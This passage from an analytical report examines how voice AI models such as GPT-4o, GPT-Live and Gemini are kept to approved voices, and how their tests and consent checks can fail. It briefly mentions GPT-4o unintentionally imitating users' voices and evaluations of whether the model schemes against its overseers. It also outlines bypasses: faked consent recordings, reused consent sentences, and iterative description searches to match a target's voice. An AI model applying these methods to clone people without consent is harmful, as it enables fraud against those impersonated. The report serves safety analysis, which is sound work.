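Combining these is probably best. On a first alarm, the system would mute the model, clear the bad audio and try the answer again. It would end the call if the alarm returned within a minute or so, or if the output was clearly closer to the user's voice than to the preset. Because most false alarms would then cause only a short pause, the developer could set a stricter threshold and catch more real deviations. Ending the call immediately makes more sense where a few words in the wrong voice could do serious damage, such as on a phone line that calls strangers.

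### Why a transcript filter can't do this

OpenAI also runs its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o say. This classifier can't catch a wrong voice, because a transcript contains only the words. "I'll be home by six" produces the same text in the preset voice, the user's voice or a politician's. OpenAI notes this limit when describing its own tests, which normally score the text of an answer but use the audio to test for voice cloning.

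Giving an audio model the transcript as well may not help either. Lee and colleagues asked 12 general-purpose audio models whether one speaker's voice stayed the same through a dialogue. When they added the other speakers' lines as text, ten of the models became worse at detecting that a turn had switched to a voice of the opposite gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's detection rate fell from 70% to 3%. The models seem to have relied more on the conversation, which still read naturally, than on the sound. A voice check should therefore use only the audio.

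A transcript filter is more useful against imitations built from accent and catchphrases, which the output check may miss. The transcript can reveal the attempt, for instance when the user asks for a named celebrity or the model claims to be somebody's grandson.

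## Testing the restriction and reading the published figures

A developer that has trained its model, limited the interface and installed an output check still has to find out how often a wrong voice reaches users. If the model leaves its voice in a share q of conversations, and the check catches a share R of them, then the share in which a wrong voice gets past the check is

u = q · (1 − R)

Suppose the model deviates in one conversation in 1,000 and the check catches 99% of these. The check then misses a deviation in one conversation in 100,000, or ten a day for a product with a million daily conversations.

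### A test in two rounds

To measure q, testers have to switch off the output check. Otherwise they can't tell a model that always keeps its voice from one that often loses it and depends on the check. Some testers should try to provoke an imitation by asking for one, playing recordings of other people, or starting a game of repeating phrases. Others should hold thousands of ordinary conversations, because a model can slip into the user's voice without being asked, as GPT-4o did in the "No!" recording.

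The second round tests the finished product through the same apps and phone lines that customers use. It can reveal faults that appear only when the model and the check run together. For example, the check might compare the speech with the wrong preset, or stop the model while a second of audio already on the user's phone keeps playing.

Measuring R requires recordings in which the developer knows exactly where the voice is wrong. Recordings in other preset voices are the easiest to supply, since the model can generate as many as the test needs. Recordings of unrelated people should include some who resemble the preset in sex, age and accent, because most unrelated voices are easy to reject.

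The most important deviation to test is the model imitating the user's own voice, and examples of it are the hardest to collect. Testers can save any imitations from the first round, but there may be only a few. They can make more by cloning volunteers' voices, with consent, and splicing clips of the clones into the model's side of a conversation. The clips should range from half a second upwards, since a shorter clip gives the check less audio to analyze. To count false alarms, the test also needs many recordings that stay in the approved voice, including whispers, laughter and shouting.

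Each language needs its own test, as do long conversations. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025) presents a toolkit that generates spoken dialogues and checks whether each character's voice stays the same. It flags any two consecutive utterances whose speaker embeddings have a cosine similarity below 0.9. Like Huang and colleagues' method, this can miss gradual drift. A similarity of 0.99 between consecutive turns corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between their embeddings. If every turn moved the voice that far in the same direction, each comparison would pass, but after ten steps the similarity to the first turn would be only 0.15. Real drift is unlikely to be so regular, but the test still needs a fixed reference for comparison.

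The conversations also have to be long enough. OpenAI used five- to ten-minute conversations in its human evaluations of GPT-Live. That is reasonable for judging how pleasant a voice is, but it would miss a change that appears after 40 minutes.

Testers can also start from a conversation that has already gone wrong. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.1, one of its language models, describes tests built on very long conversations that contain undesired behaviour from earlier models. The equivalent for voice would be to put a few seconds of the wrong voice in the model's previous turn and see whether the model returns to the preset.

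Finally, the test should include bad audio and interruptions. OpenAI found anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety behaviour weakened when the input was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes, and when there were interruptions, intentional or not. The finding wasn't specific to voice imitation, but OpenAI later linked some of the imitation cases to nearly inaudible turns.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

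More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o in four phases. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, though they may not have tested the voice restriction in all 45.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Conversations | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Single turn | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single and multiple turns | Internal tool |
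| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safety measures | Multiple turns | Internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Multiple turns in real time | Advanced Voice Mode in the iOS app |

Only the last phase resembled normal use. The first phase could not have revealed drift because each conversation had only one turn. OpenAI doesn't say which phases had the output check running, so the phases can't substitute for the model-only and full-product rounds. API testing was still under way when OpenAI published the card in August 2024.

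The testers also had to divide their time between impersonation and more than a dozen other subjects, including violence, bias, copyright, privacy and scientific knowledge. OpenAI based numerical tests on some of their findings and sometimes reused their recordings to test how well a safeguard worked across different voices.

For many of its other tests, OpenAI used Voice Engine to convert existing written questions to audio, which it then played to GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that this synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping speech of real users. It doesn't explain where the input for its voice-cloning tests came from. If much of that input was also clean synthetic speech, the tests would have left out some of the conditions most likely to make the model depart from its preset voice.

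OpenAI then tested the output check on its own. The test set contained speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had answered in a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The check caught 100% of what OpenAI calls "meaningful" deviations, a recall of 1.0, both in English and in other languages. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

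Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable test of this check. The system card includes assessments by two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, but they looked at GPT-4o's ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its overseers.

### Zero misses in an unknown number of trials

OpenAI gives no sample size for these results, and perfect recall means little without one. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

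(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

A check that catches all 300 deviations in a test could still miss up to about 1% of deviations in use. With 30 deviations in the test, the limit is nearly 10%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

The trials must also be independent. Three hundred clips of ten people may provide little more evidence than ten trials if the check tends to either catch a given speaker every time or miss them every time. In the worst case, the limit rises to 26%.

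A large total can also include few trials of the type that matters most. OpenAI described unintended imitation as rare, so it may have had far fewer real examples of imitation than of other presets, which it could generate at will. If a test contained 1,000 deviations, 20 of them genuine imitations of a user, and none were missed, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.3% overall but 14% for imitations. Languages raise the same problem. Showing a miss rate below 1% separately in each of 45 languages would take about 13,500 deviations, and OpenAI reports a single figure for all languages other than English.

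Another difficulty is that OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful". The word could exclude slips too short for anyone to notice, which would be fair, but it could also exclude half a sentence in the user's voice or a preset that has drifted considerably from the original. A developer should define the term before running the test, preferably by asking listeners which deviations they can hear. Engineers who define it afterwards may be tempted to classify the missed cases as unimportant.

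OpenAI's table gives performance "over a conversation", which suggests that one alarm anywhere in a conversation counts as a success. That would make high recall easier to achieve. In the previous section's example, 29% of two-second windows in a wrong voice passed the check. The chance that five independent windows would all pass is 0.29⁵, or about 0.2%. The same check could therefore catch almost all long deviations while missing many short ones. It might also have let several seconds of the wrong voice through before it reacted, and OpenAI publishes no figure for the delay.

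### Precision depends on the test mix

A precision of 0.96 sounds as if only 4% of the conversations that the check stops in ChatGPT were innocent. That would be true only if deviations were as common in ChatGPT as in the test. With a share π of conversations deviating, a recall of R, and a false-alarm rate f among normal conversations,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

If one in 10,000 conversations deviates, a check that catches every deviation but also stops 0.1% of normal conversations would, in a million conversations, stop 100 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. These rates are made up because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones, but a low deviation rate (π) is realistic for a fault that OpenAI calls rare.

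The formula can also be rearranged to give the false-alarm rate for any assumed mix of test recordings, given perfect recall and a precision of 0.96. The last column below shows the resulting precision in use if one conversation in 10,000 deviated.

| Share of deviations in the test | False alarms per million normal conversations | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41,667 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 4,630 | 2% |
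| 1% | 421 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 96% |

In the first row, the check would cut off one normal conversation in 24, which users would surely have noticed. In the last row, almost no users would encounter a false alarm. OpenAI's published precision is compatible with both rows. The true figure is probably in between, because a test with only one deviation in 10,000 recordings would have to be enormous to contain enough deviations. This is a guess about how OpenAI built its test.

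A check with low precision in use can still be a good one. In the example with 0.1% false alarms, 999 out of 1,000 normal conversations are not interrupted, and a user who loses one can start again. But low precision should affect how a company responds to alarms. If 91% of them are wrong, suspending an account after a single alarm would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

The difference between English and other languages is also hard to interpret. If both were tested on the same mix of samples, a fall in precision from 0.96 to 0.95 means about 26% more false alarms. Because both figures are rounded, the real increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%. OpenAI has acknowledged unnecessary disconnections outside English, but they could be much more common in one language than the average across those languages.

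### The GPT-Live card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, published in July 2026, covers GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini. It describes tests run without system-level safeguards but gives no figures for voice. The 2024 GPT-4o card has figures for the output check but no rate for the model without it. Neither card therefore has both of the numbers needed to estimate how often a wrong voice gets through, and readers can't combine the two cards because they concern different models.

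After testing the version with no safety training, the internal and external red teamers did two more rounds as OpenAI improved its safeguards. They tested in several languages and with disturbed audio. According to OpenAI, the early findings led it to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default".

The result is stronger evidence about deliberate attempts at imitation than about accidents. If the model slipped into the user's voice in one conversation in 10,000, a team that held 3,000 conversations would have a 74% chance of never hearing it. "Policy-compliant" may also refer mainly to refusing requests for an imitation, and a model that refused every request could still occasionally answer in the wrong voice.

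OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes for the problems found earlier. It doesn't say whether testers tried voice cloning again on the final models. They should have, because further training can disturb a voice that was stable before, as Chen found with Qwen3-Omni.

The card has two tables of scores. One uses real recordings from users who agreed to share them and covers six subjects, such as self-harm and personal data. The other uses artificial speech and also covers hate and gore. OpenAI chose difficult cases for both, so the scores don't measure how often failures happen in normal use. GPT-Live-1 did much better than Advanced Voice Mode in many categories, scoring 0.97 against 0.74 for illicit behaviour on the real recordings. Neither table has a row for voice cloning, impersonation or keeping to the preset voice.

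The emotional reliance scores hint at the size of these tests. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on the real recordings and its predecessor scored 0.88, a difference OpenAI says is not statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, that difference would be significant with more than about 270 recordings per model, so the test was probably smaller. Even a perfect score for voice on a test of the same size could still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 1%.

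OpenAI also doesn't say in the card or its launch announcement whether it still uses the classifier from GPT-4o, or anything else that compares the sound of the output with the selected preset. The card describes checks on inputs and outputs that can steer the answer, interrupt it, play a spoken warning or end the call when they find unsafe content. A check that looks only for unsafe content would let through a harmless sentence in the user's voice.

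The July results will also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's September release for developers added custom voices and telephone support, both of which change the conditions of the test. GPT-Live-1.1 followed in the API on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate safety report for that version.

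### Google's audio model cards

Google publishes even less about voice in the cards for its audio models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a model for live spoken conversation that competes directly with OpenAI's. It reports detailed capability scores, including 95.9% on a test of reasoning about spoken questions and 90.8% on a test of calling software functions to make travel bookings.

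Google describes the kinds of safety evaluation it carried out, including automated tests, human evaluations and red teaming, but gives no results in the card. The six policies it lists cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice, but not impersonation. For risks and mitigations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model on which Flash Live is based. That may be adequate for hate speech, which a model can produce in text or audio, but unintentionally imitating a user's voice is a fault of the particular model that generates the speech.

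The August 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate is more candid in one respect, because Google DeepMind warns there that the voice may change. OpenAI has published nothing similar about GPT-Live. But Google reports no test of whether the change ever produces another person's voice, and again refers readers elsewhere for risks and mitigations. Of the four cards, OpenAI's from 2024 still has the most useful information about keeping a model to its approved voices, despite its gaps.

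### What to ask a developer to publish

A customer or regulator who wants to judge a preset restriction should start by asking for raw counts instead of percentages. For each language and each type of deviation, the developer should give the number of recordings tested, deviations missed, and false alarms among normal recordings. Anyone can then calculate limits on the miss rate and recalculate precision for the deviation rate they expect. The developer should also publish its definition of a deviation and the length of the shortest one in the test.

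The next figure to request is the result with the output check switched off, in both ordinary and hostile conversations. The developer should also report the detection delay, measured in seconds of the wrong voice that the user hears. The report should include the slowest 5% of detections as well as the average, because a few very slow detections could cause most of the harm.

Tests before launch can't show how often a fault occurs among millions of users. OpenAI draws this distinction in its GPT-5.1 report, which includes early measurements from live use for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm alongside its worst-case tests. The GPT-Live card refers to monitoring that lets OpenAI measure how common a problem is. OpenAI could therefore publish similar figures for voice, starting with the number of voice alarms per million conversations and the share that reviewers confirmed.

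To estimate how many deviations the check missed, the developer has to take a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm and examine them with a slower, more accurate method that uses the whole recording. Finding no deviations in 30,000 of these conversations would put the rate of undetected deviations below about one in 10,000. OpenAI already has recordings from users who agreed to share them for this kind of work, although these users may differ from those who didn't.

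A company can fairly withhold the threshold, the classifier's design and any prompts that reliably produce an imitation, because publishing them could help attackers. That is a weak reason to withhold the number of trials. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing whether OpenAI tested 300 deviations or 30,000, but for a bank deciding whether to use the model on its phone lines, the difference is between a possible miss rate of 1% and one of 0.01%.

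The answers should specify the model version and deployment channel they cover. The developer should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, adds a voice or opens a new channel. After a small update, it could rerun only the automated recordings and a few hundred live conversations, and save the full red-teaming for larger changes.

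## Allowing new voices without allowing impersonation

These tests are simplest when the developer knows every voice the product may use, but lists of preset voices are growing. Google Cloud offered 30 with Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, a model that reads text aloud. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's successor launched in September 2026 with more than 2,000.

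A developer that adds voices itself can vet each one before release, so a longer list need not weaken the restriction. Vetting is harder when customers add voices, because the developer has to judge voices it did not choose. OpenAI and Google let customers make a custom voice from a recording or a written description. Live translation goes further, since the system may copy the speaker's manner of speaking.

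### A sample and a consent recording

*Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to OpenAI's custom voices in December 2025. Customers still had to be eligible and apply through OpenAI's staff.

An approved customer gives OpenAI two recordings. In the consent recording, the speaker reads a set sentence saying that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects recordings that change the wording. The other recording, the reference sample, can last up to 60 seconds and, for GPT-Live, must contain at least five seconds of speech. OpenAI rejects the request if the speakers in the two recordings don't match. Otherwise it saves the voice and returns an ID, which the customer's program sends at the start of a session in place of a preset's name. Each organisation can make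 up to 20 voices.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it compares the speakers, but the obvious method is the one used for output checks, a similarity score between two speaker embeddings. The comparison should be easier here because the English consent sentence has 21 words and takes about eight seconds to read, much longer than a two-second window, and nobody is waiting for a reply. An actor who is wrongly rejected can read the sentence again, but if the system wrongly accepts a stranger's sample, the customer can use that stranger's voice until somebody notices. The developer should therefore set a much stricter threshold than it could tolerate during a conversation.

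It should also limit the number of attempts. If 1% of unrelated speakers passed as a match, someone who had 50 different people read the sentence would have about a 40% chance of getting a stranger's sample accepted. Choosing readers who sound like the target would raise that chance.

### What the match proves

Even if both checks work perfectly, OpenAI learns only that one recording contains the right words and that both recordings have the same voice. It still doesn't know whose voice it is, who uploaded the files, or whether a person ever spoke the sentence.

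A fraudster who gets into an approved account could use 30 seconds of a victim's speech from a public video as the reference sample. For the consent recording, the fraudster could have another company's cloning tool read OpenAI's sentence in the victim's voice. The words would be correct, and the speaker comparison may well report a match, for the same reason that Tang and Groh expect bank voice checks to accept clones. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), which proposes its own consent system, acknowledges that someone could generate the required phrase with another speech model.

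This fraudster can already clone the victim's voice, so OpenAI's check can't prevent that. But getting past the check would give them a model that can hold live conversations in that voice. It might also give them a better copy, because OpenAI's model would work from the genuine sample.

A simpler weakness of a fixed sentence is that a recording of it can be reused. OpenAI's sentence names neither the customer nor the purpose, so a recording an actor made for one company would contain the right words for any other. OpenAI ties each stored consent to one project, so another customer can't cite its ID, but a customer who obtained the audio file could presumably upload it as new.

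Hugging Face's proposal addresses the reuse of old recordings by changing the sentences every time. A language model writes two short sentences, one consenting to voice cloning by a named model and one about an everyday subject, which adds a wider range of sounds. The speaker reads them into a microphone, since Hugging Face recommends against accepting uploaded files. A speech recogniser then checks the spoken words, and the cloning model starts only if they match the sentences.

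Hugging Face's demonstration uses the consent recording as the reference sample, so there are no two recordings to compare and nobody can combine one person's consent with another person's voice. A fraudster who faked the consent with a clone would get only a clone of that clone, which would probably be a little worse than the first. Honest customers may want a particular performance, but the sample has to be the speaker reading whatever the system asked for.

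Having the speaker read a new sentence proves that the recording is recent, but a cloning tool can read that sentence too. Requiring a microphone doesn't rule out cloned voices either, because software can feed generated audio to a website as though it came from a microphone. Hugging Face suggests comparing speaker embeddings and collecting data about the live recording as further checks. Comparing embeddings would help when a customer wants to clone a voice from separate files, but it has the weakness already described.

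At least one company, Speechify, has put a version of this into its product. Speechify accepted a tick box when Consumer Reports tested it. Its *Voice cloning consent* describes a move from requiring only a name and an email address to using single-use phrases, with each recording checked against both the phrase and the voice to be cloned. Single-use phrases are better than OpenAI's fixed sentence in this respect, and OpenAI could adopt them without asking much more of the actor.

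For a small number of important voices, say 20, the best extra check is probably a short video call with each speaker. A member of staff could ask a few unpredictable questions and compare the person's name with the contract. A fraudster could fake the video, but would have to keep up the deception live in front of someone looking for problems.

None of this shows that the speaker understood the agreement. The actors in the Lovo case made their recordings themselves, and say that Lovo's staff misled them about the purpose. OpenAI also lets one consent recording support several voices when an actor makes more than one attempt. A customer could follow an approved calm sample with an angry one taken from the actor's other work, and the speaker comparison would not flag it because both samples come from the same person. OpenAI tells customers that the model copies a sample's tone, energy, pauses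 and habits, so the choice of sample matters to the actor. A better procedure would show the speaker each sample and play them the finished voice before the customer could use it.

The copy may also come to sound more like the speaker after they have agreed to it. Salama reports that OpenAI's December 2025 models were more faithful to the original sample than earlier ones. Since the consent sentence doesn't name a model or an end date, any limit on later use has to come from the actor's contract.

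### Google's stored voices and portable keys

Google has used two versions of this procedure. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documents the older one, Instant Custom Voice, whose consent sentence is nearly the same as OpenAI's but names Google instead. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* covers the newer one, in Gemini 3.8. Constantin reports that Google checks whether the consent recording matches the reference speaker before it creates a Gemini voice. Google Cloud's instructions for the older service don't mention this check.

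| Service | Access | Reference sample | Limit on voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI custom voices from recordings | Eligible customers, through sales | Up to 60 seconds | 20 per organisation |
| Google Instant Custom Voice | Private preview in late 2025 | Up to 10 seconds | None in total; 10 new voices a minute per project |
| Gemini 3.8 voice replication | Google's developer tools | 30 seconds | 200 stored per project, plus temporary keys |

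The limits affect which products customers can build. A company limited to 20 voices can give its assistant a brand voice, but it can't offer cloning to the public. Instant Custom Voice's limit of ten voices a minute would in principle let a single project make 14,400 a day. No developer could check that many by video call, so nearly all the checking would have to be automatic.

The two companies also differ in where they keep the voice. OpenAI stores it and gives the customer an ID. If a speaker withdraws consent, OpenAI can revoke the voice, which disables the ID. With Google's Instant Custom Voice, the customer receives a "voice cloning key", a long string of text that contains the voice data, and sends it with every request. Several devices can use the same key at once, so deleting one copy could leave others working. To withdraw the voice, Google would have to recognise the key and reject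 it.

Gemini 3.8 still offers portable keys, but they expire after seven days. Google keeps stored voices for a year after their last use, so a customer who uses a voice at least once a year can keep it indefinitely. Retention rules like this remove unused voices, but they don't require the company to check with the speaker that the permission still stands.

Constantin reports that Google also puts an inaudible SynthID watermark in all speech from its Gemini audio models, and adds C2PA content credentials, a signed record of a file's origin, to copies of real voices. The credentials may help a newspaper that receives the original file, but they won't help someone who hears the voice on the phone, because a call transmits only the sound.

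Unlike GPT-Live, Gemini 3.8 only reads text aloud, which makes custom voices safer. Google tells developers of voice agents to send it each reply from a language model. As in any cascaded system, the custom voice therefore can't change into the user's.

### Voices from a written description

When GPT-Live-1 became available to developers on 10 September 2026, OpenAI told anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact its sales team. On 16 October, OpenAI gave all API customers a second option, called prompt-to-voice. The customer describes a voice, and OpenAI creates and saves one that fits the description.

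Creating a voice from a description requires no recording or consent. Each organisation can create up to 100 voices for free, including any that its application creates for its own users. OpenAI suggests describing the accent, age, pitch, timbre, texture, loudness and speed, how masculine or feminine the voice sounds, and how distinctive it should be. Customers must not request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. They also may not create children's voices, and they must tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated.

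The looser access makes sense if the voice belongs to nobody. The customer hasn't supplied anyone's recording, so there is no obvious person to ask for consent. But OpenAI warns that other customers may generate similar voices. If a voice can resemble another customer's, it could also resemble a living person's.

Some accidental resemblance is almost certain. If a system compares V generated voices with C real people, and a fraction f of unrelated pairs sound close enough to count as a match, the expected number of matches is

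V · C · f

If an organisation uses its full allowance of 100 voices, and software compares each one with 1,000 well-known people at a false-match rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of matches is 10. The list size and the false-match rate are invented, and a match by software doesn't mean that a listener would think of the celebrity. Still, the calculation shows why a voice may sound like a real person even if nobody asked for an imitation.

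### Searching for a particular person

Deliberate imitation is the greater worry. When a customer prompts a preset voice to imitate a celebrity, the preset's timbre limits how close the match can be. Prompt-to-voice lets customers describe the timbre as well, so that limit doesn't apply.

Specifying nine qualities can greatly narrow the set of people a voice might match. If a model could distinguish five levels of each quality independently, there would be 5⁹, or about two million, combinations. In a country with 250 million adults, each combination would fit about 130 people on average. Real qualities overlap, and models follow descriptions imperfectly, so a single description will usually narrow the set much less. But there are far more than five accents, and a very unusual voice shares its combination with few others.

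An attacker could generate a voice from a description, use free speaker-recognition software to score its similarity to a recording of the target, then adjust the description and try again. OpenAI advises honest customers to work in much the same way, changing one quality at a time and comparing the results.

OpenAI makes this somewhat harder by not returning a preview, so the customer has to start a paid GPT-Live session to hear each voice. But at five cents a minute for the voice model, listening to each of 100 voices for a minute costs only $5. The limit of 100 voices is a bigger obstacle, provided that customers can't get around it by deleting voices or opening more accounts.

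Gemini 3.8 makes the search somewhat easier. Google returns a sample clip with each designed voice and allows 200 stored voices per project. Constantin also reports that Google plans a remixing feature for adjusting a voice's timbre, pitch, pace and accent. Adjusting a voice that is already close should be much more efficient than writing new descriptions. The original voice could even belong to a consenting person who sounds like the target. That would repeat the problem in the Midler case, except that software would complete the imitation.

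The published scores measure the quality of designed voices, not their resemblance to real people, so they don't settle how well any of this works. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* gives Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS 71.4 on a voice design benchmark from Hume AI, against 70.8 for ElevenLabs. The gap is much wider on accents, at 60.8 against 45.4. The accent result is a small reason for concern, since accents help identify people.

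A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit 50 volunteers, give testers a recording of each, and allow 100 attempts to match each voice using only descriptions. Listeners who know the volunteers would then hear the best attempt, an ordinary clone and a random designed voice, and say whom each reminded them of. If listeners recognized the volunteers in the best attempts no more often than in the random voices, OpenAI's open access would look reasonable. If they did so almost as often as with the clones, prompt-to-voice would be a way of cloning people without their consent, and should have controls similar to those on cloning. The researchers should also report the results after one, ten and 100 attempts to show whether a lower limit would help.

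Until such results are available, a developer can screen the finished voice as well as the description. Comparing the voice with a "no-go" list of public figures, which OpenAI suggested for cloning in 2024, would catch some attempts that a filter on names misses. With the invented rates above, the check would also block nearly one in ten legitimate voices. That is tolerable for designed voices, since the customer can generate another, but much less fair to a person who records their own voice and happens to sound like someone on the list.

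The no-go list protects only the people on it. A scammer could still imitate somebody's grandson, and the developer can't extend the list to everyone without collecting voiceprints from the whole population. To protect private individuals, the developer has to limit attempts to create new voices and watch for accounts that generate long runs of very similar ones.

### Translation in the speaker's own manner

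Live translation copies features of the user's voice, which speech products are usually not allowed to do. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.5 Live Translate works across more than 70 languages while keeping the speaker's natural tone and rhythm. Google began testing an earlier version in the Google Translate app in December 2025. Xu and Sainath write in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* that this version preserved the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

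Two people can speak at the same pitch and pace and still sound different, so Google's descriptions don't establish that the translation clones anyone's voice. But listeners use those features, among others, to recognise people. To test whether the system carries over identity as well as expression, researchers could play listeners the translated speech and ask which of several people had said the original. If listeners chose correctly far more often than chance, that would show that it does.

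Even a close copy of a voice is less dangerous in a translator than in a chatbot, because the speaker has already chosen what to say. Users who talk into the translator in their own voice can't use it to sound like another person, and if they play it a politician's speech, it should produce the same speech in another language. The main risks are that a mistranslation sounds as if the politician said it, or that a user gets the model to say something other than a translation.

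Listeners might also confuse one speaker with another. Google warns that the system can get stuck on one voice. If that happened during a business meeting, listeners might hear one person's offer in another person's voice. With a preset voice, nobody would mistake the translator for either speaker.

Consent also depends on how people use the product. In a two-way conversation, both people can at least see that a phone is translating. Xu and Sainath also describe continuous listening, in which headphones translate whatever speech is nearby. A stranger on a train hasn't agreed to a synthetic version of their speech and probably doesn't know it exists. The harm is small if only the wearer hears the audio and nobody saves it, but a recording feature would increase it.

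A developer can avoid most of these problems by translating into preset voices, with a different one for each speaker. The listener can still tell who is talking but loses some of the emotion. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces a live translator that keeps pace with the speaker, and keeping pace doesn't require copying the speaker's voice.

### Checking against the voice for the session

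An output check built for nine presets can't handle custom voices without changes. The tempting shortcut is to add every custom voice to the approved list and pass any speech that matches one of them. If a wrong voice has probability f of matching each entry, and the list has L entries, its chance of passing is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ᴸ

If the check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching a voice to any one entry on the approved list, an unapproved voice has a 0.9% chance of passing a list of nine and a more than 99% chance of passing a list of 5,000. The check would also approve a session that used another customer's voice, because that voice is on the list.

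The system should instead load one reference at the start of each session, for the voice the customer has permission to use, and compare all speech with it. The size of the list then makes no difference. The developer has to keep the reference on its own servers or sign it, so that a customer can't replace it along with the voice. OpenAI doesn't say in its custom voice guide whether it runs an output check on these sessions.

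For a voice made from a recording, the reference should come mainly from speech the model has generated in that voice. A synthetic copy never scores perfectly against the original, and the original may contain only a few seconds of speech in one mood. The developer can generate several minutes of speech in different styles, confirm that it still matches the person who consented, and use it to set the threshold. A designed voice has no original, so its reference has to come entirely from generated speech.

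Instructions can still make a custom voice drift from its original sound. OpenAI recommends repeating the original description of a designed voice in the instructions for each session. Google gives nearly the opposite advice for Gemini 3.8. It attributes most voice drift to long character descriptions and tells developers to rely on the saved voice. Both may be right, since the models are different. A customer could also change the description after the developer has approved the voice, so developers have good reason to compare the output with a stored reference instead of the latest description.

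An alarm for output that sounds closer to the user than to the selected voice is less useful when custom voices are allowed. If a person who has lost their speech uses a copy of their own voice, or an actor tests a copy of theirs, the selected voice is supposed to sound like the user.

The larger limitation is that the output check can't detect a voice that should never have been enrolled. If a fraudster gets a victim's voice through the consent procedure, the check will keep the model sounding like the victim. A developer can investigate a handful of preset voices thoroughly before launch, but the same protection for custom voices depends on the consent procedure working at every enrolment.

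Translation needs a reference voice that changes during the session. The system can build a temporary speaker embedding for each person as they talk, then check that the translated speech is closer to the current speaker's embedding than to anyone else's in the conversation. This should work better than a fixed similarity threshold, because embeddings shift with the language. The first few words are the hardest to check, since the system has little audio of the speaker yet.

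A separate text translator can also use the transcript to check whether the output means roughly what the speaker said. If the model has added a sentence the speaker didn't say, the system can stop the audio or read that sentence in a preset voice.

This check requires temporary voiceprints of everyone in the conversation, including people who never chose to use the product. The developer should keep the voiceprints only on the device where possible and delete them when the session ends.

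## What happens when the model weights are released

An output check can stop a wrong voice because it runs on the developer's computers. A ChatGPT user sends audio to OpenAI's servers and hears only what OpenAI's software lets through. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. They can include an output check and a voice menu, but these are separate programs that whoever runs the model can leave out.

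The developer also loses the controls that depend on accounts. It can't limit attempts, suspend someone who repeatedly sets off alarms, or see what people generate. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and it can't withdraw a voice. OpenAI was able to remove Sky from ChatGPT, but a preset voice that thousands of people have downloaded will keep working even if the speaker wants it withdrawn.

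Released weights do retain the effects of training, but users can train the model further, as NVIDIA's researchers did when they added voice cloning to Moshi to make PersonaPlex. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *CharDuplex* that PersonaPlex also accepts a written description of its role. A user can therefore choose both whose voice the model has and who it claims to be, which would be useful to a fraudulent caller. However, PersonaPlex isn't especially good at playing its role. Wu and colleagues' own model scored higher than PersonaPlex on all four measures of a role-playing test, including how consistent the character's personality and knowledge were.

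### Leaving out the voice encoder

A developer can also withhold part of the system. A typical text-to-speech model that copies voices has an encoder E, which turns a reference sample v into numbers that describe the voice. A generator G combines those numbers with the text x to produce new speech in coded form, and a decoder D turns the code into sound:

speech = D(G(x, E(v)))

To offer only preset voices, the developer runs E on recordings it has chosen and publishes the results, z₁ to z_K, with G and D. It keeps E to itself. Users can then compute

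D(G(x, zₖ)) for k = 1, …, K

but the download gives them no way to turn a new recording into a z. People who want only the presets lose nothing, and the model may start speaking sooner because it has no sample to process. G is unchanged, though, and can still produce many voices that aren't among the presets.

These stored voices contain much more data than the speaker embeddings that an output check compares. CrispASR, an independent project that runs Microsoft's VibeVoice-Realtime, packages each voice as a file of about 2.7 megabytes, which holds the model's internal state after processing the sample. A speaker embedding of 256 numbers takes about one kilobyte.

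### Microsoft's two VibeVoice releases

Microsoft adopted this design after publishing a model that accepted voice samples. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation, such as a podcast, with up to four speakers. According to *VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each voice comes from a sample, which enters the model only through the encoder of its "acoustic tokenizer". The encoder turns each second of audio into 7.5 sets of numbers, so a ten-second sample becomes 75 sets.

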